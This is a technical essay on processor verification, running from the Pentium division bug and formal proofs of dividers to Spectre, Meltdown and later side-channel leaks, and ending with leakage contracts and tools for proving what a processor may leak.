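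A finished Pentium took less than four hours to do 27 billion divisions, going by Pratt's figure of 75 minutes for 9 billion. Before a chip is manufactured, engineers can run such a test only on a simulator. Even a much more recent simulator would take two and a half years, at the 330 operations a second that Pouarz and Agrawal's figures imply. It is therefore not surprising that Intel found the error only once it had chips to test.

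The formula assumes that the tests are random and independent, which they seldom are. In November 1994 the programmer Andreas Kaiser ran reciprocals of random numbers on a Pentium for a day, according to *Undocumented Corner*, a column in Dr. Dobb's. Coe quotes him as having tried about 25 billion numbers, for which the formula predicts an average of 2.8 failures. Shirriff says Kaiser found 23 failing reciprocals. If they all came from that run, the failure rate was about eight times the average for random pairs, presumably because a reciprocal always has the same dividend, 1.

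Some inputs fail far more often. Coe estimated that divisors just below 3, such as 2.9999995, fail about once in 200,000 divisions, so about 600,000 tests with such divisors would have been enough. Pratt subtracted one millionth from small whole numbers and divided the results by one another, and about one division in 400 had a relative error of at least one in a million. An engineer who doesn't know about the error can't target it this precisely, but could still choose better inputs than random ones. William Kahan, who led the design of the IEEE floating-point standard, wrote a test program for SRT dividers that concentrates on the borders between the table's regions.

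Pratt points out that hand-picked tests can miss an entry that the designers believe no division can reach, because nobody will try to write a test that reaches it. Random tests do not depend on this belief, though in this case they would have needed several billion attempts.

Intel and IBM also disagreed about how often ordinary users would see an error. Intel assumed 1,000 divisions a day and estimated one error every 27,000 years. IBM assumed 4.2 million divisions a day, using numbers more likely to trigger the error, and estimated one every 24 days. Gwennap objected that a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions when it recalculates, and a division that was correct the first time will be correct every time, so IBM's divisions were not independent tests in the formula's sense. He also noted that IBM sold a competing processor. IBM's estimate does seem much too high, since Nicely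 is the only user well documented as having noticed the error in his own work.

### Three accounts of the cause

Intel explained the error in a white paper, Sharangpani and Barton's *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor* (1994). According to the passage that Shirriff quotes, Intel generated the table numerically, then loaded it into the PLA with a script that mistakenly left out a few entries. *Core Technologies* (1995), a BYTE magazine article, adds that the script was written in C, that it dropped five of 1,066 entries, and that nobody compared the PLA with the table afterwards. Sharangpani and Barton worked at Intel and had access to the people involved, which supports this account, but Intel has not published the script.

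Shirriff argues that the table itself was wrong. Because the truncation can lower the index by 1/8, a designer has to move some of the borders between regions down by 1/8, but only where this makes the rule stricter. The upper limit of the digit 2, the line p = (8/3)d, should not have moved. In the faulty chip, this border follows a line exactly 1/8 lower, which accounts for all 16 missing entries. It would be a strange coincidence for a copying error to drop the top entry of every column. Pratt, who could only infer the table from wrong results, had already suspected in 1995 that someone had lowered this line by mistake.

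The third account comes from Robert Colwell, the architect of Intel's next processor, the Pentium Pro. As Shirriff summarises Colwell's book *The Pentium Chronicles*, shortly before the release managers pressed the designers to save space, so they shrank a table inherited from the 486. The designers had a proof that the change was safe, and the testers relied on it, but the proof was wrong. Shirriff objects that the 486 had no such table, since it used a different algorithm. The faulty PLA also had eight empty rows, which anyone trying to save space could have removed. Colwell had worked in Oregon and the Pentium team in California, so he may have heard the story second-hand.

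Intel's correction also suggests that saving space was not the aim. The corrected chip, which Shirriff also examined, has fewer terms in its PLA than the original, with 74 rows instead of 112, although Gwennap reported at the time that Intel had added a few. Intel put 2 in every unused cell above the border as well as in the missing ones. This made the exact position of the border irrelevant, so the table no longer needed the many rows that had described its ragged edge.

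The wrong boundary line is the best-supported explanation because it is the only one that predicts which entries are missing. It doesn't explain how the mistake was made. Shirriff suspects that Intel's "script" was the program that calculated the table, which would make Intel's statement true but misleading. Although the details of Colwell's account don't fit, a faulty proof that no remainder could reach the top cells would have produced the same pattern.

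### Which check would have caught it

A tool has to check only 2,048 inputs to compare the PLA with the intended table, so even simulation would amount to a proof. This comparison would have found all the missing entries if a script dropped them from a correct table, but it would have passed if the table was wrong from the start, because the PLA matched it.

The Pentium contained a circuit that made a similar comparison to find manufacturing defects. As Shirriff describes, it fed inputs to the PLA in a pseudo-random order and condensed the outputs into a 13-bit checksum. If Intel had derived the expected checksum from a correct table, practically every chip would have failed the test. Intel must therefore have derived it from the faulty table, so chips with that table passed.

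A layout-versus-schematic (LVS) check would very likely have passed, since the transistors in the layout presumably matched those in the netlist. It could have caught the error only if the missing lookup-table entries had been lost between the netlist and the layout.

A proof of the remainder bound doesn't need an intended table. For each cell and its digit q, it has to establish that

if |p| ≤ (8/3)d, then |p − qd| ≤ (2/3)d

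for every p and d that can select the cell. The bound holds at the start, because p is below 2 and d is at least 1, and if every cell passes, each step preserves it. The bound is therefore an inductive invariant and holds for the whole division. The faulty cell for divisors just below 1.5 fails at once. With d = 1.49 and p = 3.9, p is within the limit of 3.97, but q = 0 leaves |p − qd| at 3.9, and the maximum is 0.99.

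Such a proof would have rejected all 16 missing entries, including the 11 that never cause an error, because it covers every remainder within the bound, not only those that occur. Edelman warns that a verifier that doesn't account for unreachable cells may reject a correct table. But an engineer who marks cells as unreachable has to prove that they are. If the designers had entered their belief about the top cells as an assumption, the proof would have passed and the error would have remained.

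| Account of the cause | Comparison of the PLA with the intended table | LVS | Proof of the remainder bound for the PLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A script dropped entries from a correct table | Finds the error | Misses it, unless the entries disappeared after the netlist | Finds the error |
| The table followed the wrong boundary line | Misses it | Misses it | Finds the error |
| A faulty proof justified a smaller table | Finds it only if the reference is the old table and the removed entries still count | Misses it | Finds the error, unless it assumes that the removed entries are unreachable |

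The proof also has to be about the PLA itself. If a script did drop the entries, a correct proof about the table on the designer's computer would have missed the error.

Little is public about the formal methods Intel used on the Pentium. In *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (2009), Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues at Intel date the company's first concerted effort to verify floating-point circuits to the Pentium Pro. That effort was a one-off research project to find out whether such verification was feasible. If the Pentium's designers had a proof about their table, people had probably checked it by hand. Pratt considers such proofs worse than none, because they make a computer-checked proof seem unnecessary.

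### Proofs about dividers after 1994

Researchers soon showed that the methods of the time could have found the error. In 1995 Randal Bryant, who had made binary decision diagrams practical for circuits, used them to check a table like the Pentium's. The diagram of a complete divider would be far too large, but the diagram of a single step is manageable. Checking one step is enough because the bound is inductive. Bryant also used the method to generate a correct table. Edelman notes that it is unclear whether Bryant's tester could have been applied directly to the Pentium chip.

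Clarke, Khaira and Zhao published a more general method in 1996. Ordinary model checkers treated a circuit as separate bits, which made an equation such as next p = 4(p − qd) awkward to express. Their word-level model checker could represent functions from bits to whole numbers, so an engineer could write the equation as a property to check. They applied it to an SRT divider like the Pentium's.

In the same year, Ruess, Shankar and Srivas used the proof assistant PVS to verify the theory of SRT division for any base. They then verified a base-4 circuit, including its table, for operands of any length. Their general theorem reduces verifying a new divider to checking a list of conditions on its table and datapath, so another team can reuse most of the proof.

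Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann used the proof assistant ACL2 to verify the division algorithm of AMD's K5, a competitor of the Pentium. The K5 divided by multiplying instead of using SRT division. It looked up a rough value of the divisor's reciprocal, improved it in two rounds of multiplication, and used this value to compute four long pieces of the quotient, which it added up. The three proved that the sum is the exact quotient, correctly rounded, for all operands in the processor's longest format. Their proof covers the rounding, which a proof about an SRT table does not. But they assumed that the circuits for addition and multiplication work, so the proof applies to the algorithm and not to the gates. Russinoff later produced proofs for the K7.

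### Replacing tests with proofs at Intel

Kaivola and colleagues recount how Intel extended its proofs over several processor generations. On the Pentium Pro, researchers set out to verify all the floating-point datapaths, the circuits that compute results, as opposed to the control circuits. With the Pentium 4, this verification became part of normal product development. For the Core 2, engineers verified almost every datapath in the execution cluster, the part of the processor that carries out calculations, and began to reduce testing of the cluster.

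For the Core i7, proof became the main method for checking that cluster, which implements more than 2,700 microinstructions, the simple operations into which the processor breaks down its instructions. The engineers still used simulation for early checks and some stress tests, but dropped coverage-driven testing, in which a team lists interesting situations and runs random inputs until all of them have occurred. Five to eight people worked on the proofs at any time, for a total of about 20 person-years. Kaivola and colleagues say this team was slightly larger than a typical testing team.

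Their main technique was symbolic simulation. Instead of 0 or 1, each input carries a variable, and the simulator computes a formula for every signal. An AND gate with inputs a and b outputs the formula "a AND b". A single run then covers all values of the inputs, which for an operation on two 80-bit numbers is 2^160 combinations. For each microinstruction, the engineers proved that

constraints on the inputs and internal state ⇒ result = specification(source values).

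Most microinstructions needed only one direct simulation. Division and square root did not fit in one simulation, so the engineers split these proofs into steps. They also had to prove the constraints on the internal state, using an invariant with about 800 parts. The chip switches off the clock in idle sections to save power, and this made the invariant so large. Conditions that would normally follow from the inputs then need their own proofs.

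Other constraints described what the rest of the processor sends to the cluster, and the team couldn't prove these within the cluster. Instead, they automatically converted these assumptions into checks that ran during simulations of the whole chip. Many of the assumptions needed correction. Because the design kept changing, the team reran some of the proofs every night and all of them every week.

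Three errors in the cluster still reached silicon, and Intel fixed them before mass production.

- An operation that stored a floating-point number could signal an event wrongly for negative infinity. The specification had treated this signal as irrelevant.
- When two program threads updated the same kind of setting at once, one thread's value could overwrite the other's. The team had not yet verified that piece of logic at tape-out.
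- The cluster reported the wrong type of fault for certain memory addresses. It correctly followed its agreed protocol with the memory cluster, but the protocol itself didn't produce the result that the architecture requires.

Whole-chip testing had caught two more errors before tape-out. One was a wrongly raised floating-point flag. The RTL and the specification had both inherited material from an earlier processor and missed an intended change, so they agreed. The other was in control logic that the team had not yet verified. Of the five errors, Kaivola and colleagues attribute three to wrong specifications, two to unfinished work, and none to a proof that accepted a circuit violating its specification.

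No other cluster of the processor had fewer errors that reached silicon. This is good evidence that proofs can replace most testing of such a component, but the comparison wasn't controlled. Calculations have precise specifications, and the team could reuse years of earlier proofs. Kaivola and colleagues do not give the numbers for the other clusters.

The proofs left out much of the processor. The model they used did not include memory or caches, and represented only the signals that the execution cluster exchanges with the memory cluster. Other teams tested the clusters that fetch, decode and schedule instructions. The microcode programs that combine microinstructions into complex instructions were a separate task. Most of the verification of stored state came after the first tape-out.

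### Current practice

After the Core i7, Intel worked on the specification, which was the weak point in most of the missed errors. Slides by Intel (2010) describe a two-stage method. An automatic equivalence check compares the RTL of the execution cluster with a reference model, and a theorem prover connects the reference model to a more abstract specification. The second proof should expose a wrong table entry in the reference model if the abstract specification defines division itself rather than using the same table.

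Other companies also combine automatic checks with human guidance. Russinoff later took his method from AMD to Arm, where he verified floating-point units that include SRT dividers.

For a divider, an engineer usually still has to supply an invariant, such as the remainder bound, and prove it step by step. The theorem covers the value of the quotient but not the time the division takes, which on some processors depends on the operands and can reveal them to an attacker.

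## Why Spectre passed checks of functional correctness

A side channel is a way to learn a secret from something other than a program's output, such as the time a calculation takes. In January 2018 researchers published two kinds of side-channel attack, Spectre and Meltdown, that could read protected data on billions of processors. Neither attack requires the processor to produce a wrong result, so a check that only compares results with the instruction set architecture (ISA) can't find the weakness they exploit.

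Side channels were known decades before Spectre. Hill, Masters and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectre and Meltdown Processor Security Vulnerabilities*, recall a 1970s attack on the TENEX operating system. TENEX compared a typed password with the stored one and stopped at the first wrong character, so an attacker who could tell where the comparison stopped could guess the password one character at a time. The US Department of Defense worried about side channels in its security criteria of the mid-1980s, but most computer architects outside the security field considered them a modest concern at most.

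### Caches, predictions and discarded work

A processor may have to wait several hundred clock cycles for a value from main memory, so it keeps copies of recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories on the chip. When a program reads a location that isn't in the cache, the processor copies a whole line of memory, typically 64 or 128 bytes, into the cache so that the next read of that line is fast. The ISA does not mention caches, because a read returns the same value whether or not it comes from a cache. But a program that times its own reads can work out which lines are in the cache, and from this infer what another program on the same chip has been doing.

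A processor would also have to wait at a branch, such as an `if`, whose condition depends on a value that hasn't arrived yet. To avoid this, it predicts the outcome from a record of earlier branches, saves a copy of its registers, and carries on along the predicted path. It keeps the results if the prediction was right; otherwise, it restores the registers and takes the other path. Intel's Skylake processors can have up to 224 instructions in progress at once, and the results of each become final only when all earlier instructions have finished.

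*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "transient" for instructions whose results the processor later discards. Discarding the results restores the registers and keeps the instructions' writes out of memory, but it doesn't restore the cache. The program's results are still correct, because the contents of the cache never change the value of a read. Designers had assumed for the same reason that wrong predictions had no security implications.

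### Spectre and Meltdown

Suppose a program reads entry x of an array for an untrusted user, after checking that x is less than the array's length. In the first variant of Spectre, the attacker sends valid requests until the branch predictor expects the check to succeed, then sends an x that is too large. While the processor waits for the array's length, it transiently reads a value beyond the end of the array, which may be secret. It then uses this value to select a second address to read. When the length arrives, the processor discards both values, but the second read has already brought a line into the cache whose address depends on the secret. The attacker finds the line by timing reads.

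The program has no error by ordinary standards, since it makes the right check and never returns anything from outside the array. Kocher and colleagues confirmed the attack on Intel and AMD processors and on Arm-based phone chips. They also wrote a JavaScript program that read the memory of the browser running it. Browsers run JavaScript from any website a user visits and rely on software checks to confine it. A second variant of Spectre manipulates the prediction of where a jump leads, rather than whether a branch is taken.

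The Meltdown attack bypasses a hardware check on memory access. The kernel, the core of an operating system, marks its memory as off limits to ordinary programs, and a program that tries to read it triggers an exception. In *Meltdown*, Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) found that Intel processors let later instructions use the forbidden value before the exception took effect. The processor discarded these instructions, but they could already have left a trace in the cache. Lipp and colleagues used such traces to read kernel memory at up to 503 kilobytes per second. On Linux and OS X, this included all of the machine's physical memory, because the kernel maps all of it into its address space.

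Lipp and colleagues point out that the forbidden value never reaches a register that the program can read, and that the processor raises the exception as it should. This behavior complies with the ISA.

### A toy processor with a secret

A toy processor has an empty cache, a secret bit s in protected memory, and two ordinary memory words, A and B, that both contain 0. Its program is a branch followed by a read of A into register r1. The processor mispredicts the branch and, before detecting the error, transiently reads A if s = 0 or B if s = 1. It then discards the value and continues with the real read of A, which takes 5 cycles if A is in the cache and 200 if it isn't.

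| | Run with s = 0 | Run with s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Word in the cache after the transient read | A | B |
| Register r1 at the end | 0 | 0 |
| Memory at the end, apart from s | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Cycles from the correction of the branch to the end | 5 | 200 |

The ISA requires that r1 end up equal to A and that memory stay the same. It sets no limit on the number of cycles, so it allows both runs, and refinement holds. A model checker would also prove an assertion that r1 ends up equal to A.

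Noninterference is the property that changing a secret changes nothing an observer can see. If p stands for the public inputs and view for everything the observer can measure, then it requires that

view(p, s) = view(p, s′) for all p, s and s′.

The toy processor violates this condition because an observer with a clock sees 5 cycles in one run and 200 in the other. This difference indirectly leaks information about s, even though the processor threw away the only value that depended on s. If view covered only r1 and the public memory, the condition would hold. A proof of noninterference therefore rules out only leaks through the attacker measurements it includes.

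### Why no property of single runs is enough

Engineers couldn't catch Spectre by giving a model checker an assertion about time, because an assertion describes single runs, and neither run of the toy processor is suspicious by itself. A read that takes 200 cycles is normal if the word isn't in the cache.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) makes this precise. An ordinary property is a set of permitted runs, and a system satisfies it if all the system's runs are in the set. Suppose a set P captured the requirement that time must not reveal s. A processor whose reads always take 5 cycles reveals nothing, so P must contain its two runs, s = 0 with 5 cycles and s = 1 with 5 cycles. For the same reason, P must contain s = 0 with 200 cycles and s = 1 with 200 cycles, the runs of a processor whose reads always take 200 cycles. But then P contains both runs of the toy processor, which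 does reveal s, so no such set can exist.

An engineer could write a stricter property, such as that every read takes exactly 200 cycles. This would imply noninterference but prevent the cache from speeding up reads. The property needed is that the time does not vary with the secret, and only a comparison of runs can show that.

Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on the whole set of a system's runs a hyperproperty. A limit on average response time is another example, because whether one slow response is acceptable depends on all the others. Combining several copies of the system turns some hyperproperties into ordinary properties. For the toy processor, a tool could run two copies side by side with the same public inputs and different secrets, and check that both always finish in the same cycle. This resembles the miter in equivalence checking, except that the two circuits are identical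 and their secret inputs differ.

### How freedom in a specification can carry a secret

Refinement preserves every ordinary property. If every run that a specification allows satisfies such a property, so does every run of any implementation that refines it. Engineers can therefore prove the property for an abstract design and rely on it in the finished one.

Refining a system can break noninterference. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so an observer who sees a 1 learns nothing for certain. A version that always outputs the secret bit refines this system, because the original allowed each of its outputs, but it reveals the secret every time. Likewise, a memory whose specification lets it answer two pending reads in either order could choose the order according to a secret bit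 and still satisfy that specification.

Hardware specifications leave many such choices open. *Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) gives the example of interrupts, which are requests from a timer or a device that make the processor pause its current program. An ISA often doesn't specify after which instruction the processor must respond. A processor that responded at once if a secret bit was 1, and later if it was 0, would still obey the ISA. The number of cycles an instruction takes is also left open, and in the toy processor the secret determines it.

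A design can correctly refine a secure specification and still leak secrets, which some computer scientists call the refinement paradox. McIver and Morgan reply that it isn't a paradox, since refinement preserves only the properties its definition covers. It doesn't preserve speed, for example, and nobody finds that paradoxical. They are right about the mathematics, but chip designers still have a problem because they need the choices a specification leaves open to make processors fast. According to the blog Computer Architecture Today, the techniques that ISAs leave open have improved performance more than a hundredfold. The specification has to allow these choices but forbid them from depending on secrets. This is one aim of the leakage contracts that Lau and colleagues use.

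### The false premise

Programmers have long reasoned that software can rely on a chip's ISA because the chip implements it. The same reasoning can be applied to a program that guards a secret.

1. If the program runs as the ISA describes, its results don't depend on the secret.
2. Every result that the chip produces is one that the ISA allows.
3. An attacker can observe nothing except these results.
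4. Therefore, an attacker learns nothing about the secret.

If a program checks its array indexes properly, and the chip executes it as the instruction set specifies, its results don't reveal secret data. Functional verification tries to establish that the chip follows the specification, and Spectre gives no reason to doubt that it does. The assumption that an attacker can observe only the program's results is false, because the attacker can also measure time.

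Adding time to the ISA would not repair the argument. If the ISA specified that a read may take any number of cycles, time would become one of the results and the third premise could be true. But the first premise would then be false, because the ISA would allow the time to depend on the secret.

The argument holds for software that only needs correct answers. A payroll program computes the same wages on a processor with Spectre as on one without, and Kocher and colleagues note that the attack threatens the secrecy of data but not its integrity. But many security techniques, including browser sandboxes, memory-safe languages and the separation of processes, also depend on the processor to carry out the software's safety checks faithfully, and a transient instruction can run ahead of those checks.

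Andrew Myers of Cornell University described the same mistake at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Beyond Spectre* (2019). Computer systems are built in layers, and each layer relies on the specification of the one below. Before Spectre, most people thought a system was secure if every layer refined its specification, but these specifications left out how long instructions take. Hill and colleagues trace the omission back to IBM's System/360 of 1964, whose instruction set architecture defined correct hardware by what it did, regardless of timing. That definition allowed the same software to run on fast and slow machines.

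### "Operating as designed"

On 3 January 2018 Intel said that the new methods could gather data from devices "that are operating as designed". It rejected reports that a "bug" or "flaw" caused the problem and that only Intel's products were affected, saying that many other companies' processors were susceptible too.

A few hours later Torvalds (2018), who created the Linux kernel, replied on its mailing list to an Intel engineer's patch for the second variant of Spectre. He wanted Intel to admit its processors had problems "instead of writing PR blurbs that say that everything works as designed". He thought a competent engineer would make sure speculation did not cross between protection domains, for example from a user's program into the kernel.

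Hill and colleagues blame the definition of correctness rather than one company's chips. They call for an "Architecture 2.0", under which a correct processor would also have to prevent leaks through timing. *Why 'Correct' Computers Can Leak Your Information*, a commentary in a computing journal, says the proposal may not be completely achievable. The alternative is to patch against each new attack as it appears, much as society manages crime. Kocher and colleagues likewise want instruction set architectures to specify what information a processor may expose.

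Intel's statement is accurate if "designed" means that the processors followed their ISA. But a design can work as intended and still not meet its users' needs, and the problem was a flaw even though other companies' processors shared it. It is more useful to ask whether the designers could have been expected to prevent the leak, and the answer is different for the two attacks.

Meltdown is harder to justify than Spectre. Kernel memory is marked to keep programs from reading it, and the processor had this mark when it fetched the data, but it let other instructions use the data before acting on the permission check. Hill and colleagues explain that a processor can avoid Meltdown by making instructions that depend on a read wait for the read's permission check. In 2018, Intel announced Cascade Lake, a processor with a hardware fix. Linux Magazine's *Torvalds is Not Happy with Intel's Patch,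 Calls it Garbage* quotes an exchange in which Torvalds said Meltdown should be easy to fix and that leaving it in place would be "completely unacceptable".

In the first variant of Spectre, the processor has no such mark. It receives a comparison and a branch, and nothing distinguishes a check that protects a secret from one that ends a loop. A script and the browser around it can also share one protection domain, so Torvalds's rule would not separate them. The protection therefore has to be added to the software. The program can make the processor wait after the check, or it can use a calculation to keep the index within the permitted range, so that even a transient read stays inside the array. Both methods require someone to find the vulnerable places in existing programs, and waiting can slow the program considerably.

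Spectre and Meltdown also differ in which processors they affect. The first variant of Spectre worked on most fast processors, including those from Intel, AMD, IBM and Arm. Kocher and colleagues described Meltdown as specific to Intel, but Hill and colleagues later listed some designs from Apple, Arm and IBM as well. Their list does not include AMD's processors, which suggests that a processor can be fast without checking permissions late.

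The way security reviews were organised may also have played a part. Ernie Brickell, who had run an Intel team that reviewed the security of proposed features, told the National Academies' workshop that his team found and fixed many problems at the design stage. It did not review features that new chips inherited from older ones. Caches and speculation were both old features by then, so this kind of review could easily have missed how they interacted, though Brickell did not say that this explained Spectre.

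Manufacturers still argue about what counts as a new vulnerability. In a bulletin about a timing difference in the string instructions of its Zen processors, AMD called the behaviour a variant of known techniques "rather than a new vulnerability". Because of that classification, AMD's existing advice to software developers remains the remedy.

### A divider that returns the right quotients

The Pentium's divider returned wrong quotients because of a faulty table. In April 2026, AMD disclosed a fault in the dividers of its Zen and Zen+ processors, which the researchers who found it named Floating Point Divider State Sampling. The affected dividers return correct quotients, but they can expose data from earlier divisions to transient instructions of another program, which can pass the data on through a side channel.

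Thomas Nicely noticed the Pentium error because his sums were wrong. A user could check every quotient from a Zen processor by hand and find no errors. A proof like the one Russinoff wrote for AMD's K7, that each result equals the exact answer after rounding, could hold for its divider. The divider could also satisfy the bound on the remainder that would have exposed the Pentium's faulty table. Both properties describe the result of a division in terms of its own operands, and neither covers what another program can learn from data left in the divider.

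Daniel Weber and five colleagues found the fault and reported it to AMD. *TREVEX* (2026) describes the program they used, which tests finished chips. Researchers had found most earlier attacks of this kind by hand, and existing automatic tools either looked for variants of known attacks or needed information that manufacturers rarely release, such as the RTL. TREVEX needs neither the RTL nor a model of what the instructions do. It looks for any unexpected flow of data from one execution context to another during transient execution. It therefore checks the chip against a simple expectation that contexts stay separate, instead of against a description of the processor.

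The team ran TREVEX on 20 microarchitectures from Intel, AMD and the Chinese manufacturer Zhaoxin. TREVEX reliably rediscovered known vulnerabilities on the chips that had them, which is good evidence that the method works. It also showed that Zhaoxin's processors were vulnerable to the Floating Point Value Injection attack and revealed a new variant of that attack on AMD's processors. AMD considers the variant part of a vulnerability already on record. As with any test, a clean result doesn't prove that a chip has no leaks.

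Opinions differ on how serious the divider fault is. *TREVEX* reports that even a malicious website could use it to obtain data from other security domains, including the operating system. AMD (2026) rated its severity as low, at 2.0, and considers the practical risk limited because the fault exposes only a restricted kind of data and privileged code seldom uses floating-point numbers. Xen's hypervisor advisory, *x86* (2026), warns that an attacker might infer data belonging to other guests, the operating systems that share the machine. AMD's point about privileged code is less reassuring there, because ordinary programs in a neighbouring guest may do a lot of floating-point arithmetic.

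The operating system can close the divider leak by setting one bit in a control register. Kocher and colleagues demonstrated Spectre on Ryzen processors from the first Zen generation, so the divider fault went unreported for eight years while researchers were searching such chips for leaks.

### Defences with gaps of their own

Kocher and colleagues warned in 2018 that software and microcode defences should be regarded as stopgaps. The history of the second Spectre variant, which manipulates the predicted destinations of jumps, supports their warning. AMD adopted a defence called retpoline, which replaces risky jumps with specially prepared return instructions. The Retbleed attack defeated it, and the Inception attack defeated AMD's next defence. AMD then deployed a third, saferet. Intel's defences have a similar history. *Branch Privilege Injection*, for example, showed that a program could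 get around the hardware separation of predictions on six generations of Intel processors, because the predictor updates its records after a delay.

Many of these defences clear the predictor's records, or isolate them from the attacker's, before the kernel uses them. Trujillo and Yan point out in *TONTOU* that these defences assume nothing can contaminate the records in between. With saferet, this gap is only two instructions long, and it is easy to confirm that neither is harmful.

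But an interrupt can arrive between them. The processor then runs the kernel's interrupt handler before returning to the protected code, and the handler's branches and returns change the predictor's records. Ordinary programs can set timers that cause interrupts, so an attacker can try to time one to arrive in the gap. Trujillo and Yan call this interrupt injection. People had thought that interrupts would at worst add random noise, since the handler is part of the trusted kernel. The mistake resembles the assumption that kept the model checker from finding the queue's overflow.

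The researchers tested four processors from Intel and AMD and caused mispredictions in the kernel on both companies' chips. They built a complete attack for AMD's Zen 2. On a machine running Linux with the latest defences, it read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second with about 92% accuracy. Reading a gigabyte at this speed would take about six years, but an attacker can look for something small. The attack found the file that contains the scrambled administrator password in 5 of 10 attempts, taking 18 minutes.

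On Intel's processors, researchers demonstrated mispredictions but no complete attack. MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* reports that nominally the same hardware protection worked on one generation of Intel processors but failed on another. A result for one processor therefore may not apply to the next, even if both manuals list the same defence.

The manufacturers again disagreed about who was responsible for addressing this. AMD released a patch. In *TONTOU* (2026), an August announcement, Intel groups the behaviour with older attacks that its guidance already addresses. It plans no further guidance and says it has seen no complete attack on its processors. Trujillo and Yan object that the guidance doesn't mention interrupts and that Linux's default defences don't stop the technique. Arm told them that it does not actively protect against this kind of leakage.

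Trujillo and Yan suggest clearing the predictor's records a second time, at the end of each interrupt. This looks workable on AMD's processors. On Intel's it could make the problem worse, because the attack there depends on interrupts leaving the predictor in a consistent state, and clearing the records would make that state more consistent. A dedicated instruction on newer Intel chips seems to help. Blocking interrupts during the gap would also work, but would probably slow the computer too much to be practical.

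## Specifying and proving what a processor may leak

After Spectre, chipmakers patched one leak after another without a specification of what a processor must keep secret. Hardware alone can't guarantee that secrets never affect timing. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) gives the example of a program that waits one second if a secret bit is 1 and a hundred seconds if it is 0, which leaks the bit on every reasonable processor.

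*Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues, 2020) proposes a leakage contract between programmers and hardware designers. The contract specifies, in terms of the ISA, which events in a program may influence what an observer can measure. Programmers keep secrets out of those events, and hardware designers make sure that nothing else leaks.

### The constant-time policy

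The best-known contract comes from cryptography. Under the constant-time policy, only these things may show:

- which way each branch goes
- the addresses that the program reads and writes in memory
- the operands of instructions whose duration varies, such as division on many processors

The values that the program loads, stores and adds must stay hidden. Despite the policy's name, a program may take longer for some public inputs than for others, as long as its secrets don't affect the time. A programmer who needs x if a secret bit is 1 and y if it is 0 can't use an `if`. Instead, the program can turn the bit into a mask m of all 1s or all 0s and compute (x AND m) OR (y AND NOT m), which takes the same steps either way.

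Many cryptographic libraries follow this policy, some with formal proofs. But a proof about software depends on assumptions about the hardware. Lau and colleagues point out that HACL*, a verified library, relies on multiplication always taking the same time, which isn't true of some Arm and older Intel-compatible processors.

### Contractual noninterference

Let p stand for everything public, including the program, and let s and s′ be two possible values of the secret data. Let leak(p, s) be the sequence of events that the contract exposes when the program runs exactly as the ISA describes, and view(p, s) what the observer measures on the chip, cycle by cycle. Lau and colleagues call the following condition contractual noninterference. For every p,

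if leak(p, s) = leak(p, s′) for all s and s′,

then view(p, s) = view(p, s′) for all s and s′.

In words, if the secret does not affect the events that the contract exposes, it does not affect anything the observer can measure. The second line is the noninterference condition that the toy processor violated. The programmer is responsible for making the first line true. If a program branches on its secrets, the first line is false, and the chip may leak them without violating the contract.

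Suppose a multiplier takes one cycle if either operand is 0 and four cycles otherwise. The contract exposes one bit for each multiplication, recording whether an operand was 0. A program that multiplies a secret number k by 7 exposes a different bit for k = 0 than for k = 4, so the contract doesn't protect k. The programmer can fix this by setting the lowest bit of k to 1 before multiplying, if the calculation allows it. Neither operand is then ever 0, so the contract requires the chip to hide k.

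Now suppose that a designer adds a second shortcut, for operands equal to 1.

| k | Number multiplied by 7 | Bit exposed by the contract | Cycles with the zero shortcut only | Cycles with both shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | No operand is 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | No operand is 0 | 4 | 4 |

With both shortcuts, the exposed bits are equal but the times differ, so the multiplier violates the contract, although every product is still correct.

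Guarnieri and colleagues' version of the condition is stricter because it applies to each pair of secrets separately. In the unprotected program, k = 4 and k = 5 expose the same bit, so the program must take the same time for both, even though it reveals when k = 0.

### Contracts for processors that speculate

For a processor that predicts branches, a contract must also specify which instructions' events it exposes. Guarnieri and colleagues considered contracts that expose only events on the correct path, and others that also expose events on mispredicted paths for a limited number of steps. They proved which of these contracts several abstract processor models satisfy.

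A simple processor without speculation satisfied the constant-time contract for the correct path. Speculative processors did not, even with the hardware defences that the researchers studied. With those defences, they did satisfy a weaker contract, which also allows them to leak every value that the program loads on the correct path. That is enough for a browser that confines an untrusted script, because the script never loads data from outside its sandbox on the correct path. But an encryption program has to load its key, and a mispredicted branch may then leak it, so the program needs extra checks or barriers even with these defences.

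These proofs were about models on paper, which omit many small buffers found in a real design. Some of the attacks that followed Spectre exploited those buffers, so later work checked the RTL.

### Model checking with copies side by side

Contractual noninterference compares two runs of the ISA and two runs of the chip. A model checker could treat all four runs as one large circuit, but this quickly becomes too slow. *Specification and Verification of Side-channel Security for Open-source Processors via Leakage Contracts* (Wang, Mohr and colleagues, 2023) reduces this circuit to two copies of the chip. Its tool, LeaVe, reads the contract's events from the instructions as the chip completes them. This assumes that the processor implements its ISA correctly, which needs a separate proof.

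The two copies run the same program with different secrets. If one copy completes an instruction before the other, LeaVe pauses it until the other catches up. LeaVe first assumes that every register and wire has the same value in both copies. When a solver finds a step that breaks one of these assumptions, LeaVe discards that assumption and tries again. This removes the assumptions about registers that hold secrets. If the remaining assumptions imply that both copies complete their instructions in the same cycles, the proof is finished.

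Wang and colleagues applied LeaVe to three open RISC-V cores and some variants. The table gives the strongest contract the tool could prove for each. All of these contracts also expose which instructions run.

| Core | Time for the proof | What else the contract exposes |
|---|---|---|
| DarkRISCV, three stages | 11 minutes | Nothing |
| Sodor, two stages | 98 minutes | Branch outcomes |
| Ibex, default version | 25 hours | Branch outcomes; whether a divisor is 0; whether memory addresses are aligned |
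| Ibex with a small cache | 23 hours | Branch outcomes; whether a divisor is 0; memory addresses |
| Ibex with a variable-time multiplier | 22 hours | The same as the default version, plus the operands of multiplications |

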